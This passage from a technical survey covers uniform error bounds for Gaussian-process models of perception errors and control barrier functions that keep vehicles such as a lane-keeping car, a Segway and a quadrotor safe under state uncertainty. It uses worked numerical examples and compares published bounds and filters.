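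The norm measures both height and roughness. A single bump of height H has norm H/σ_f, so with σ_f = 0.2 m an error bump of 0.3 m has norm 1.5. Rapid changes increase the norm much more. For the squared-exponential kernel, a function that takes the values +H and −H one length scale apart has a norm of at least 2.3 H/σ_f. If the values are only a tenth of a length scale apart, the minimum is 20 H/σ_f.

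Some perception errors have no finite norm. The squared-exponential kernel's space contains no functions with jumps, so no value of B is large enough for the lane detector that reports 1.5 m for a whole stretch of positions. The space also excludes a constant bias of 0.4 m, but adding a constant to the kernel fixes this.

### An exploration term and a noise term

The bound of Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, separates what the data leave unexplored from what noise has distorted. Write ρ² for the constant noise variance used in the fit and α(x̂) = (K + ρ²I)⁻¹k* for the weights that the GP gives to the recorded errors, so that μ(x̂) = Σ αⱼeⱼ. Since eⱼ = r(x̂ⱼ) + wⱼ,

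r(x̂) − μ(x̂) = [r(x̂) − Σ αⱼ r(x̂ⱼ)] − Σ αⱼwⱼ.

The bracket is the error that would remain with noise-free data. For a function with norm at most B it is never larger than B·σ̃(x̂), where

σ̃² = σ_r² − ρ²‖α‖²

and σ_r² is the posterior variance of r, without the noise at the new reading. This exploration term is large where samples are missing and shrinks as they fill in.

The remaining sum is the training noise weighted by the GP. Teutsch and colleagues treat several kinds of noise, and the most useful here is sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails fall at least as fast as those of a Gaussian with some standard deviation σ_w. At one fixed reading, the noise sum stays below √(2 ln(2/δ)) · σ_w‖α‖ with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, the factor multiplying σ_w‖α‖ is 2.7.

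There are infinitely many readings, so dividing δ among them is impossible. The proof therefore lays a grid of Z points over the readings, fine enough that every reading lies within a small distance ζ of a grid point, and divides δ among the grid points. Between grid points, the continuity of the kernel limits how much the weights, and with them the noise sum, can change. For one fixed data set the result is

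η(x̂) = B·σ̃(x̂) + √(2 ln(4Z/δ)) · σ_w‖α(x̂)‖ + Δ,

where Δ covers the gaps in the grid. A very fine grid costs little because Z appears inside a logarithm. Take readings between −3.5 and 3.5 m, a length scale of 1 m, σ_f = 0.2 m and ρ = σ_w = 0.1 m. With ζ at one micrometre, the grid has 3.5 million points, the factor is 6.2 and Δ is below a millimetre for a hundred samples. A grid a thousand times coarser would only lower the factor to 5.0. With four inputs of the same range, the micrometre grid gives a factor of about 11.6.

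### Comparison with other probabilistic bounds

Most earlier bounds multiply the posterior standard deviation by a single number. The tightest widely used one follows from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, and Fiedler and co-workers wrote it out in 2024. Its width is σ_r(x̂) times

B + (σ_w/ρ) √(ln det(I + K/ρ²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

It needs no grid, but it charges for noise even where there are no samples and hence no noise.

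Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, avoid B by assuming that r is a sample from the GP prior. They also assume that the noise is Gaussian and independent, with the same variance everywhere. They also use a grid, with M points, and obtain the width √(2 ln(M/δ)) · σ_r(x̂) plus a remainder to cover the gaps between them. The remainder requires a limit on the slope of r. Engineers can take this limit from prior knowledge or use the GP prior to derive one that holds with high probability.

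Their bound suits errors rougher than the norm assumption permits. With the squared-exponential kernel, the prior can produce functions close to any continuous function. However, the 95 percent probability now also covers the random draw of r, so the bound may fail every time for a particular module that is atypical of the prior. Scampicchio and colleagues explain that a sample from a GP lies outside the kernel's function space with probability one, so neither assumption implies the other.

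To compare the widths, take the numbers above, B = 2, δ = 0.05 and a single recorded error.

| Half-width of the interval for r | At the recorded reading | Far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GP interval, 1.96σ_r (not uniform) | 0.18 m | 0.39 m |
| Bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis | 0.43 m | 0.95 m |
| Lederer and colleagues | 0.55 m | 1.2 m |
| Teutsch and colleagues | 0.58 m | 0.40 m |

The newest bound is the widest at the sample because of the grid factor, but it is by far the narrowest of the uniform bounds away from the sample. If engineers record a hundred errors at the same reading instead of one, the newest bound's exploration term there falls to 1 mm and its noise term falls to 6 cm.

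In tests with up to 1,000 samples and one to three inputs, Teutsch and colleagues found that their uncertainty region was smaller than that of the thesis bound in every setting, and the difference was greater in higher dimensions. A 2021 bound by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe was up to 7.5 percent smaller than theirs when data were scarce, but larger with more samples because its noise factor grows with the square root of the number of samples.

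The comparison also included a control problem with a one-dimensional state x, whose next value is 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x). The controller has to learn f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x) from noisy samples, then choose an input u between −2.05 and 2.05 that keeps the next state at or above 0.05x for every value of f within the error bound. The success rate is the share of 1,000 test states at which such an input exists. The thesis bound had the lowest rate. The 2021 bound led by at most 1.1 percent with few samples, and the new one overtook it as data accumulated. The success rate shows how restrictive each bound is, but it doesn't measure how often the controlled system violates the constraint.

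The experiment uses B = 1, which is too small for this f. The points where sin(10x) is ±1 lie 0.31 apart, more than four times the kernel's length scale of 0.07, so the kernel correlation between them is practically zero. The sum of the squares of f at these points, about 4, is therefore a lower limit on its squared norm, which makes the norm at least about 2. The comparison of widths is still informative, but the theorem does not guarantee safety in this example. B was too small here even though f has a known formula, and it will be harder to choose for a neural network's errors.

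### Bounds that allow biased or correlated noise

A different group of results assumes a limit on the size of the noise and nothing about its distribution. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, prove that if no noise value exceeds w̄ in size, then

|r(x̂) − μ(x̂)| ≤ σ_r(x̂) √(B² − c) + w̄ Σ |αⱼ(x̂)|

at every reading, with certainty. The number c, which a computer finds by solving an optimisation problem, accounts for the part of the norm that r needs just to fit the data.

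Averaging over more errors does not reduce the noise part of this bound. For a hundred errors at one reading, the weights αⱼ add up to almost one, so the noise part stays close to w̄. This is correct if all the errors might be off in the same direction.

Reed and colleagues also give a narrower bound that holds with a chosen probability, but only at one reading at a time. Their corollary extends it to a region by using the largest width there, but this does not make the bound uniform in the sense needed here. The wider band lowers the chance of failure at each reading, but the bound can still fail at different readings for different data sets, so the chance of a failure somewhere in the region can be higher than the chance at any single reading. Teutsch and colleagues also classify the result as non-uniform.

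In *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025) limit only the sum of the squared noise values. They compute the exact worst case at each reading, so no narrower bound can be valid under the same assumptions. In their simulations, this bound was much narrower than the thesis bound for small data sets, but it stopped improving after a certain number of samples, while the probabilistic bound kept shrinking. They warn that such shrinking intervals can be misleading if the noise is not independent with mean zero.

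The warning matters for perception, where w is the difference between an error and the mean error at the same reading, rather than sensor noise. Whether the values of w behave like independent noise depends on how engineers pick the states. Frames from a recorded drive show neighbouring states, so their values of w are correlated. If engineers instead draw each state independently from one fixed distribution, the values of w are independent and have mean zero, given the readings.

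### From a bound on r to a set that contains the state

All these bounds concern r, but the set must also allow for the scatter. For a state x with reading x̂ = s(x), the error is x − x̂ = r(x̂) + w, and therefore

|x − x̂ − μ(x̂)| ≤ |r(x̂) − μ(x̂)| + |w| ≤ η(x̂) + |w|.

Suppose that |w| never exceeds some limit w̄(x̂) at any state with reading x̂. Then the set

{x : |x − x̂ − μ(x̂)| ≤ η(x̂) + w̄(x̂)}

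contains the true state for every state in the region at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. That probability refers to the training data alone. If the data are good, the set never misses in service under the same conditions. For a state with several uncertain components, engineers can apply the argument to each component with an equal share of δ and obtain a box.

The scatter must be bounded, because if errors at a reading could be arbitrarily far from r, no bounded set would contain them all, however accurately the GP estimated r. Gaussian scatter is unbounded, so a 95 percent interval around r excludes some states by design. In that case, a uniform error bound can support a claim about average coverage but not about every state.

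Replacing the probabilistic η with a deterministic one removes the last element of chance and the dependence on sampling. The function r can then be any function in the kernel's space that has norm at most B and stays within w̄ of the error at every state; it need not be the mean error. For the ambiguous reading, r can be the midpoint between the two positions, with w̄ = 1 m. After many samples of the two positions at this reading, in the ratio 99:1, the fitted position is still 0.98 m, but the half-width is now about 2 m, half from η and half from w̄. The set runs from about −1 to 3 m and contains both positions, as it would for any other ratio.

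Such a set is mostly empty space, which a set made of separate pieces could leave out. Building it also requires knowing w̄, the farthest apart that two states with the same reading can be. In the lane-detector example, w̄ follows directly from the 1 m stretch of positions that share a reading. For a neural network, engineers would have to estimate w̄ from samples, and a limited sample can miss a rare confusion like the one at −1 m. The size of the state space is always a valid upper limit on w̄, but using it makes the set too large to be useful.

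The Dubins vehicle and cart-pole benchmarks have no scatter, so w̄ is zero and coverage at every state requires only a valid bound on r.

### Noise that varies with the reading

Sun and colleagues fit a separate noise level at each reading, whereas the bound above assumes the same level everywhere. Teutsch and colleagues also prove a version for correlated noise, which describes the noise by a matrix C and replaces σ_w‖α‖ with √(αᵀCα). This version also covers independent noise whose level varies with the reading, because C can be diagonal with a different variance for each sample.

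The theorem does not directly cover the estimator from the previous section, because it assumes μ is computed with the constant term ρ²I rather than the diagonal matrix Λ of fitted noise variances. Dividing each recorded error by the noise standard deviation at that reading, n(x̂) = exp(z(x̂)), removes this mismatch. The rescaled errors eⱼ/n(x̂ⱼ) have noise level one everywhere. The matching kernel is k(a, b)/(n(a)n(b)), and r/n has the same norm under this kernel as r has under k.

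A constant-noise GP with ρ = 1 on the rescaled data has the posterior mean

(1/n(x̂*)) k*ᵀ(K + Λ)⁻¹E,

which is the heteroscedastic estimate divided by n(x̂*). Teutsch and colleagues' theorem applies to the rescaled problem, and multiplying its bound by n(x̂*) gives a uniform bound for the original one. The noise level has to be a continuous, positive function, as an exponential of a smooth z is.

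As with Bloor and colleagues' bound, engineers must fix the noise levels before seeing the errors, but here the levels must also be true upper limits. The required level can be much higher than the standard deviation when the scatter is lopsided. For the ambiguous reading with the 99:1 split, the standard deviation is 0.20 m, but the smallest valid sub-Gaussian level is about 0.65 m. Using 0.20 m would understate the chance that the rare position distorts the estimate.

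### The unknown norm

B, the upper limit on the norm, is the hardest number to supply. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm in 2024 and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into such a limit. They also tested SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system while trying only settings it has classified as safe. With a valid formula and the true norm, none of 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting. With a norm of 2.5, which was too small, 1,338 runs did, although the stated failure probability of 1 percent allows about 100. When a constant factor of 2 replaced the formula, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe setting.

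Data alone do not show whether the assumed norm bound B is large enough. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains that the smoothest function passing through noise-free samples has a norm no larger than the true function's, so the value engineers can compute, √(EᵀK⁻¹E), is a lower bound. This value rises as samples accumulate, and several methods estimate its limit by extrapolating either its growth or the convergence of the fit. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm from data and comes with a proof of safety. Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem, because the exploration term grows in proportion to B and soon leaves the controller no safe command.

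A limit L on the slope of r is easier to interpret. Fiedler and co-workers built a version of SafeOpt whose safety depends only on such a limit and on bounded noise. When applied to perception, the same reasoning limits the difference between the error at a new state and a recorded error eⱼ to at most L·d + 2w̄, where d is the distance between the two readings. This bound requires neither a kernel nor B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest obtaining L from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations.

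Perception engineers can safely run their module on simulated images, so they can sample densely to look for steep or rough stretches of r. Users of SafeOpt cannot experiment as freely, because every trial could damage the real system. Dense sampling would still miss a narrow jump between two samples, and such a jump would invalidate both L and B.

### Tuned kernels and chosen samples

These theorems also require a fixed kernel. A fitted length scale that is too long is dangerous because the kernel's space then leaves out functions as rough as r. In their 2021 experiments, Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions with a length scale of 0.2 and fitted them with 0.5. The bound failed more often than stated for 6 of the 50 functions when the stated failure probability was 1 percent, and for 13 when it was 0.01 percent.

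In the opposite case, with true length scale 0.5 and fitted length scale 0.2, the band contained every function in every repetition. When the fitted length scale is too short, the function still belongs to the resulting larger space, but its norm there can be greater by a factor of up to (ℓ_true/ℓ_used)^(d/2), where d is the number of inputs. The paper's conclusion that the theorem holds unchanged in this case is therefore slightly too optimistic. Engineers who shorten the length scale should multiply B by this factor, which is 1.6 in the experiment and 6.25 for the same length scales with four inputs.

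Other bounds explicitly allow for a wrong kernel. The one in the 2021 paper restored coverage in the difficult case, but its bands were about 95 wide on average, for functions like the plotted example, which has norm 2 and stays between −2 and 2. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) follows the Bayesian route. It starts from lower and upper limits on the length scales and constructs a band that contains the error band of every GP whose length scales lie between them. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) derives limits on kernel parameters from prior knowledge of the system.

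Teutsch and colleagues treat the sample locations as fixed, which causes a subtler problem when engineers choose new samples in response to earlier results. The thesis bound and the main theorem of the 2021 paper allow each new input to depend on all earlier data, as long as the noise that follows still averages to zero. These results seem to cover engineers who add samples where their controller has failed.

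But those engineers choose true states, while the input to the regression is the reading. If they sample more heavily near −1 m, they change the mix of states behind the ambiguous reading, and with it the mean error r that the GP is supposed to learn. The early and later samples then scatter around different functions, which violates the assumptions of any theorem about a single fixed r. This problem doesn't arise where only one state could have produced each reading. Elsewhere, a fresh batch again helps, provided that engineers draw it from one fixed distribution and use the adaptively chosen samples only to design the model. The deterministic bounds do not need this precaution, because their r does not depend on the mix of states.

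### Testing on fresh states

Since B, w̄ and the kernel are all uncertain, a set should also pass an empirical test. Engineers draw new states at random, run the perception module on each, compute g(x̂) from the reading and count how often the true state lies outside the set. These states must not be used to fit the GP, tune the kernel or choose the size of the set. If the test leads to changes, the next test needs new states.

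If the true miss rate is m, the probability that N independent trials produce no miss is (1 − m)^N, which falls below 5 percent once m exceeds roughly 3/N. So after N trials without a miss, engineers can state with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most about 3/N. Showing a rate below 5 percent requires 59 trials without a miss, below 1 percent requires 299, and below 0.1 percent requires 2,995. If one miss occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/N.

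A set designed for 95 percent coverage will normally miss sometimes, so confirming its confidence level takes more data than the zero-miss rule suggests. In 1,000 trials, engineers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent only if they see at most 38 misses. A set that misses exactly 5 percent of the time would produce about 50 misses.

The trials have to be independent. Three thousand consecutive frames from one drive contain far less information than three thousand separately drawn states, because estimates from neighbouring frames tend to be right or wrong together.

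A single overall count measures only average coverage, so it can hide poor coverage at a state like −1 m. If one state in 10,000 is confused with another in this way, 300 random trials will include no such state 97 percent of the time. Engineers should therefore divide the state space into regions, for example by lateral position and heading, and test each region with its own sample. The regions have to be defined by the true state, because grouping by reading would put +1 and −1 m together and the measured coverage would again be 99 percent.

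Testing many regions requires a stricter standard in each, because every additional region is another chance to pass by luck. With 20 regions, dividing the 5 percent among them raises the bound on the miss rate in each region from 3/N to about 6/N. About 600 trials per region, or 12,000 in all, would then show that the miss rate is below 1 percent in every region, provided there were no misses. The result for each region is still an average, so a small enough pocket of errors can go undetected. Engineers can look for such pockets by using smaller regions where the reading changes abruptly or where distant states have similar readings.

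Anyone with a simulator can also test whether the whole procedure is reliable. They draw a new training set, refit the GP, check whether the true function stays within the bound on a dense grid of states, and repeat this many times. The share of repetitions without a single miss estimates the probability that the bound holds at all states at once, which can be compared with the confidence stated for a uniform bound. Fiedler and colleagues ran this kind of test on artificial functions in 2021 and found that the result depended on how they built the functions. When they built the rough functions from a few kernel bumps, the bound with the wrong length scale appeared to hold. Its failures appeared only when they used a different set of basis functions.

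## Certifying safety against every state in the set

A high-confidence set contains the states the system may be in, and the controller needs one command that is safe for all of them. Sun and colleagues obtain such commands from control barrier functions, a standard tool for keeping a system inside a safe set when the controller knows the exact state.

### Control barrier functions

A barrier function h gives every state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a lane with lines at ±3.5 m, one choice is h(p) = 3.5² − p², where p is the car's lateral position relative to the lane centre. This function is 12.25 at the centre and falls to zero at the lines. The car stays in the lane as long as h does not become negative.

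Nagumo found the minimum requirement in the 1940s, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain. Provided that the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary, a set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any boundary state. This condition places no limits on the system's behaviour inside the set. Some later methods required that h never decrease anywhere, which is too strict, because a car that had reached the lane centre could then never leave it. A control barrier function allows h to decrease, but more slowly the closer it is to zero:

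∇h(x)·f(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes when the system is in state x and receives command u. The function α is continuous and increasing with α(0) = 0, and is unrelated to the GP weights αⱼ of the previous section. At the boundary, the inequality reduces to Nagumo's condition. For h to be a control barrier function, every state must have an available command that satisfies the inequality.

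Sun and colleagues use α(h) = 0.1h. With time in seconds, a positive h can then fall at a rate of at most a tenth of its current value per second, so h(t) ≥ h(0)·exp(−0.1t) and h stays positive. Outside the set h is negative, so the inequality forces h to rise, which moves the system back toward the set.

As an example, let the controller set the car's lateral velocity directly, so that ṗ = u in metres per second. The gradient of h is −2p, and the condition becomes

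−2pu + 0.1(3.5² − p²) ≥ 0.

At p = 3.0 m this condition becomes −6u + 0.325 ≥ 0, so the car may move towards the line at up to 0.054 m/s. For a real car, h must also depend on the heading, because an invariant set has to limit both position and heading.

When the command enters the dynamics linearly, the inequality has the form a(x) + b(x)·u ≥ 0, where b is the effect of the command on h and a is everything else. In the lane example, a = 0.1h and b = −2p. Many controllers use this form as a safety filter, in which an ordinary controller proposes a command and solving a small optimisation problem gives the nearest command that satisfies the inequality. Sun and colleagues instead train a neural network to output safe commands, as the next section describes.

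### The robust barrier condition

If the controller has only a reading x̂, the same command must satisfy the inequality at every state in the high-confidence set:

∇h(x)·f(x, c(x̂)) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in g(x̂).

The robust barrier condition must hold for every state in the set. Suppose the set contains all positions from 2.6 to 3.4 m. Each position p limits the velocity to 0.1(3.5² − p²)/(2p), which is 0.106 m/s at 2.6 m and 0.010 m/s at 3.4 m. The controller has to respect the smallest of these limits, so an uncertainty of 0.4 m on either side of 3.0 m reduces the permitted velocity from 0.054 to 0.010 m/s.

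If the set runs from −4 to 4 m, no single command works for every state in it. At 4 m the car is outside the lane and must move back at 0.047 m/s or faster, so u must be at most −0.047. At −4 m, u must be at least 0.047.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, point out that the condition only needs to hold on the part of the high-confidence set that lies inside the safe set. If the car started in the lane and every command so far has been safe, it is still in the lane, and the controller can rule out positions beyond the lines. In the example, this leaves positions from −3.5 to 3.5 m, and u = 0 is the only command that satisfies the condition over that range. The drawback is that the condition no longer requires the controller to steer the car back if it has in fact left the lane, for example because an earlier set missed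 the true state.

Standing still is safe here only because this car does not move without a command. Nanayakkara and colleagues also consider the system ẋ = x + u, which drifts away from zero by itself and must stay between −1 and 1. With h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h, the condition is 1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0. Suppose the estimate is zero and the error can be as large as d. Once d exceeds 1/√3, or about 0.58, the states d and −d require commands of opposite sign, so no single command satisfies the condition for both, even though all the possible states may be well inside the safe set.

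### The safety theorem

Sun and colleagues prove that the set where h is nonnegative is invariant if two things hold. The set g(s(x)) must contain x for every state x, and the controller must satisfy the robust barrier condition at every reading. The proof takes only a few lines:

1. Take any state x. The perception module reports x̂ = s(x), and the controller issues the command c(x̂).
2. By the first assumption, x is in g(x̂).
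3. The robust barrier condition holds at every state in g(x̂), so it holds at x.
4. The closed loop ẋ = f(x, c(s(x))) therefore satisfies the ordinary barrier condition at every state, and the theorem for known states gives invariance.

The controller does not need to know which state in the set is the true one. In Sun and colleagues' design, the network receives only the centre of the ellipsoid, not its size. Two readings with the same centre but different uncertainty therefore get the same command, which must be safe for every state in the larger ellipsoid.

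### Containment at 95 percent of states is not enough

Step 2 needs containment at every state, but the experiments use ellipsoids with a 95 percent confidence level. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this level applies to each state separately and that a guarantee for trajectories needs further theory.

The theorem's assumptions are slightly stronger than necessary. If the closed loop is smooth enough, then by Nagumo's condition invariance depends only on the states on the boundary. If a set misses the true state when the car is in the middle of the lane, the controller may give a poor command, but the car still cannot cross the line if the sets at the line contain the true state.

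The boundary is also where average coverage is least informative. In a lane 7 m wide, two 17.5 cm strips, one along each lane line, contain 5 percent of the positions. The sets could miss the true position everywhere in those strips and still have 95 percent coverage over the lane. Suppose the car is on the line at 3.5 m but its set ends at 3.3 m. The condition at 3.3 m allows an outward velocity of 0.02 m/s, which takes the car out of the lane.

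Sets built from a uniform error bound and a limit on the scatter, as in the previous section, meet the premise whenever the bound holds.

### When the perception module jumps

Step 4 relies on a theorem that Sun and colleagues state for differentiable controllers. Ames and colleagues require a Lipschitz controller, one whose command changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state. In the closed loop the command is c(s(x)), and Sun and colleagues explicitly do not assume that s is smooth. If the reading jumps, the command can jump too, even if the network is smooth.

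If the controller's command jumps, the differential equation may have no ordinary solution. Suppose the controller commands 0.05 m/s to the right whenever the car is left of some position, and 0.05 m/s to the left otherwise. The car can then neither rest at that position nor move away from it. In practice, the car would jitter around that position.

A different argument covers this case, which the published proof does not. Control theorists often model such jitter by allowing, at a jump, any velocity that is an average of the velocities at nearby states. If the barrier condition holds at all those states, their velocities v satisfy ∇h·v ≥ −α(h), up to differences that vanish as the states get closer. The inequality is linear in v, so the averages satisfy it too. With α(h) = 0.1h, h·exp(0.1t) then never decreases along the path, so h cannot become negative.

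This argument requires the barrier condition to hold slightly outside the safe set as well as inside it. Sun and colleagues' theorem meets this requirement because it covers the whole state space. If the controller disregards all states outside the safe set, as Nanayakkara and colleagues allow, the argument no longer applies and the closed loop does have to be Lipschitz.

### Replacing the set by a radius

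The robust barrier condition contains infinitely many inequalities, one for each state in the set. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace them with a single stricter one. They assume that the true state is within a distance ε of the estimate, and that a and b change by at most L_a and L_b per unit of distance. At the true state, a is then at least a(x̂) − L_a·ε, and b·u is at least b(x̂)·u − L_b·ε‖u‖. The command is therefore safe if

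a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u − ε(L_a + L_b‖u‖) ≥ 0.

If some command satisfies this condition with some margin at every estimate that can occur, h is a measurement-robust control barrier function. The term with ‖u‖ tightens the condition for large commands, because uncertainty in b makes their effect on h less certain. It also turns the safety filter from a quadratic program into a second-order cone program, a convex problem whose constraints involve the lengths of vectors. Fast solvers exist for these problems.

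In practice, engineers often let the filter violate the inequality with a large penalty, so that the solver always returns a command. Dean and colleagues prove that this relaxed filter is Lipschitz, but it no longer guarantees safety. They also assume that the measurement changes smoothly with the state and determines it uniquely. This avoids the problem with jumps but excludes measurements that more than one state could produce.

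Replacing the set with Lipschitz constants makes the condition stricter than necessary. In the lane example, L_a is 0.7, the steepest slope of 0.1(3.5² − p²) within the lane, and L_b is 2. The table compares the permitted velocities in metres per second, with the estimate at the centre of each interval.

| Possible positions | Robust barrier condition | Measurement-robust condition |
|---|---|---|
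| 3.0 m exactly | u ≤ 0.054 | u ≤ 0.054 |
| 2.6 to 3.4 m | u ≤ 0.010 | u ≤ 0.007 |
| −2 to 2 m | −0.206 ≤ u ≤ 0.206 | no command |
| −4 to 4 m | no command | no command |

In the third row, the car is at least 1.5 m from either line and could stay where it is. The measurement-robust condition still fails because it combines the value of a at the centre with the steepest slope, which occurs only at the lines.

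*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of loss, which comes from bounding a and b separately. In its example, the estimate is 1 and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. The command u = 2 satisfies the barrier condition at every possible state, yet the measurement-robust condition has no solution. In this system, b is positive at the states where a is negative, so the command helps at the states that need it. The separate bounds miss this because they allow for the worst a and the worst b together, which no single state produces.

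Their own filter treats a and b jointly. The pairs (a(x), b(x)) for all x in the uncertainty set form a region, and replacing this region with its convex hull does not change which commands are safe. If the hull is a polytope (a shape with flat faces) or an ellipsoid, duality reduces the infinitely many inequalities to a finite problem that a solver can handle at every control step. For other shapes, engineers have to enclose the hull in a slightly larger polytope or ellipsoid.

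### From the GP ellipsoid to a radius

The Gaussian process supplies the estimate and error radius that the measurement-robust condition needs. The estimate is the corrected reading x̂ + μ(x̂), and the error radius is the ellipsoid's longest semi-axis, √q · maxᵢ σᵢ(x̂). This radius changes with the reading, which the theory allows.

But a ball around an elongated ellipsoid contains many states that the GP has ruled out. The ellipse for the car in the earlier example has semi-axes of 0.49 m and 0.073 radians. A ball of radius 0.49 has 6.7 times the area and allows heading errors of 0.49 radians, or 28 degrees, where the ellipse allows only 4 degrees. If engineers centre the ball on the raw reading, the radius must also cover the predicted error of 0.30 m, so it grows to 0.79 and the area to 17 times that of the ellipse. Rescaling the state so that typical errors have the same size in every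 component reduces this excess.

Van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, measured how much a varying radius can help. A simulated square robot, 1 m wide, had to pass between obstacles while the accuracy of its position estimate varied from place to place. With one worst-case radius for the whole area, the filter required on average 0.97 m of free space beyond the robot's diagonal. A radius that followed the local accuracy reduced this to 0.45 m. Adding local Lipschitz constants, and a supervisor that relaxed them when the robot got stuck, reduced it to 0.34 m, and only this version reached the goal. However, the supervisor relaxes the constants by ignoring the steepest measured slopes, which gives up the worst-case guarantee.

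The thesis sets the radius to three standard deviations and gives the confidence as 99.7 percent. That is correct for one coordinate, but for two independent coordinates the confidence is 98.9 percent.

### The largest tolerable error

Dean and colleagues also ask how accurate perception has to be for the measurement-robust condition to have a solution. The most helpful command of a given size points in the direction of b(x̂), and its net contribution is ‖u‖(‖b(x̂)‖ − L_b·ε). If the bracket is positive, a large enough command always satisfies the condition. Otherwise the best command is zero, and the condition then requires a(x̂) > L_a·ε. A solution therefore exists when

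ε < max{ ‖b(x̂)‖/L_b , a(x̂)/L_a }.

This limit depends on the estimate, but engineers who specify a perception module want a limit for each true state. The estimate can be up to ε away from the true state, so ‖b(x̂)‖ can be smaller than ‖b(x)‖ by L_b·ε, and a(x̂) smaller than a(x) by L_a·ε. The condition already subtracts these amounts once, to cover every state within ε of the estimate. Subtracting them twice halves the tolerable error:

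ε < ½ max{ ‖b(x)‖/L_b , a(x)/L_a }.

In the lane example, the error limit is 0.88 m at the lane centre, falls to 0.72 m at 1.45 m from the centre, and then rises to 1.75 m at the lines. It is largest at the lines because the formula does not bound the command. With the car on the line and an error of 1.74 m, the estimate can be 1.76 m, and the condition then requires an inward velocity of 7.6 m/s. For a system with realistic limits on its commands, the tolerable error can be much smaller.

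The formula is still useful for deciding where the perception module has to be accurate. Dean and colleagues use it to derive how densely to sample the training data, as the next section explains.

### Tests on a Segway

Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The safe set limits the vehicle's pitch angle and pitch rate. A virtual camera films the vehicle from a fixed position at 15 frames per second, and a learned model estimates its position and pitch from each image. The model is kernel ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum like the posterior mean of a GP but gives no variance. They trained it on 800 images from a regular grid of positions and pitch angles, whose labels contained Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1.

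The researchers assumed a largest error of 0.2 and started the vehicle from the same state with each filter. The vehicle left the safe set with the standard filter, which treats the estimate as the true state, but stayed inside with the measurement-robust filter. The largest estimation error was 0.183 with the standard filter and 0.201 with the measurement-robust one. The second error slightly exceeded the assumed limit, so the theorem did not apply to the run that stayed safe. The vehicle probably stayed safe because the Lipschitz bounds left some margin. These bounds were not certain either, since the researchers estimated the constants from the steepest slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can miss steeper slopes in between.

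Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, repeated the comparison on a real Segway that estimated its position with an onboard stereo camera. The vehicle drove at 1 m/s towards a limit 2 m from the origin. The researchers used motion-capture data to set the maximum position error at 0.4 m. With the standard filter, the true position crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds, although the estimated position stayed within it. Both positions stayed within the limit with the robust filter, which solved its cone program 250 times per second on the vehicle's computer.

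### When a safe command runs out

A filter can satisfy the robust barrier condition at every step until it reaches a state estimate for which no command satisfies it. In simulations by Nanayakkara and colleagues, a system had to stay outside an oval region while the estimate of each of its two coordinates could be off by up to 0.5. They used Tan and colleagues' filter, which finds a safe command whenever one exists, but several runs still reached estimates for which none existed.

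This happened because b changed sign within the uncertainty set, so a command that increased h at one possible state decreased it at another. Nanayakkara and colleagues therefore add a second barrier function that keeps the system where b has one sign, in effect keeping it on one side of the obstacle. In that region, a strong enough command in the right direction is safe at every possible state, provided that the command has no upper limit.

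This doesn't work for the lane, because confining the car to the left half, where b keeps its sign, only adds a second line that the car must not cross. The theorems therefore cover the oval obstacle but not a set like |p| < 3.5, for which the only remedy is a smaller uncertainty set.

Requiring safety at every state in the set can also cause problems near obstacles. When the set contains positions on both sides of the direct path, the filter may find no good way to turn. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several filters on a simulated quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state, using 1,000 runs for each filter and error level. At position errors of up to 0.3 m, the quadrotor violated a safety constraint in 17.7 percent of runs with a standard filter. With Tan and colleagues' filter,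 it had no violations but failed to reach the goal in time in 2 percent of runs. That filter took 45 ms per step, compared with 0.5 ms for the standard filter.

Filters that tighten the inequality only at the estimate are faster. The one in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) subtracts a margin that grows with ‖b(x̂)‖. Rober and colleagues tried it with two settings, and it violated a constraint in 15.5 percent of the runs with one and 3.8 percent with the other, because its margin does not adapt to the size of the error.

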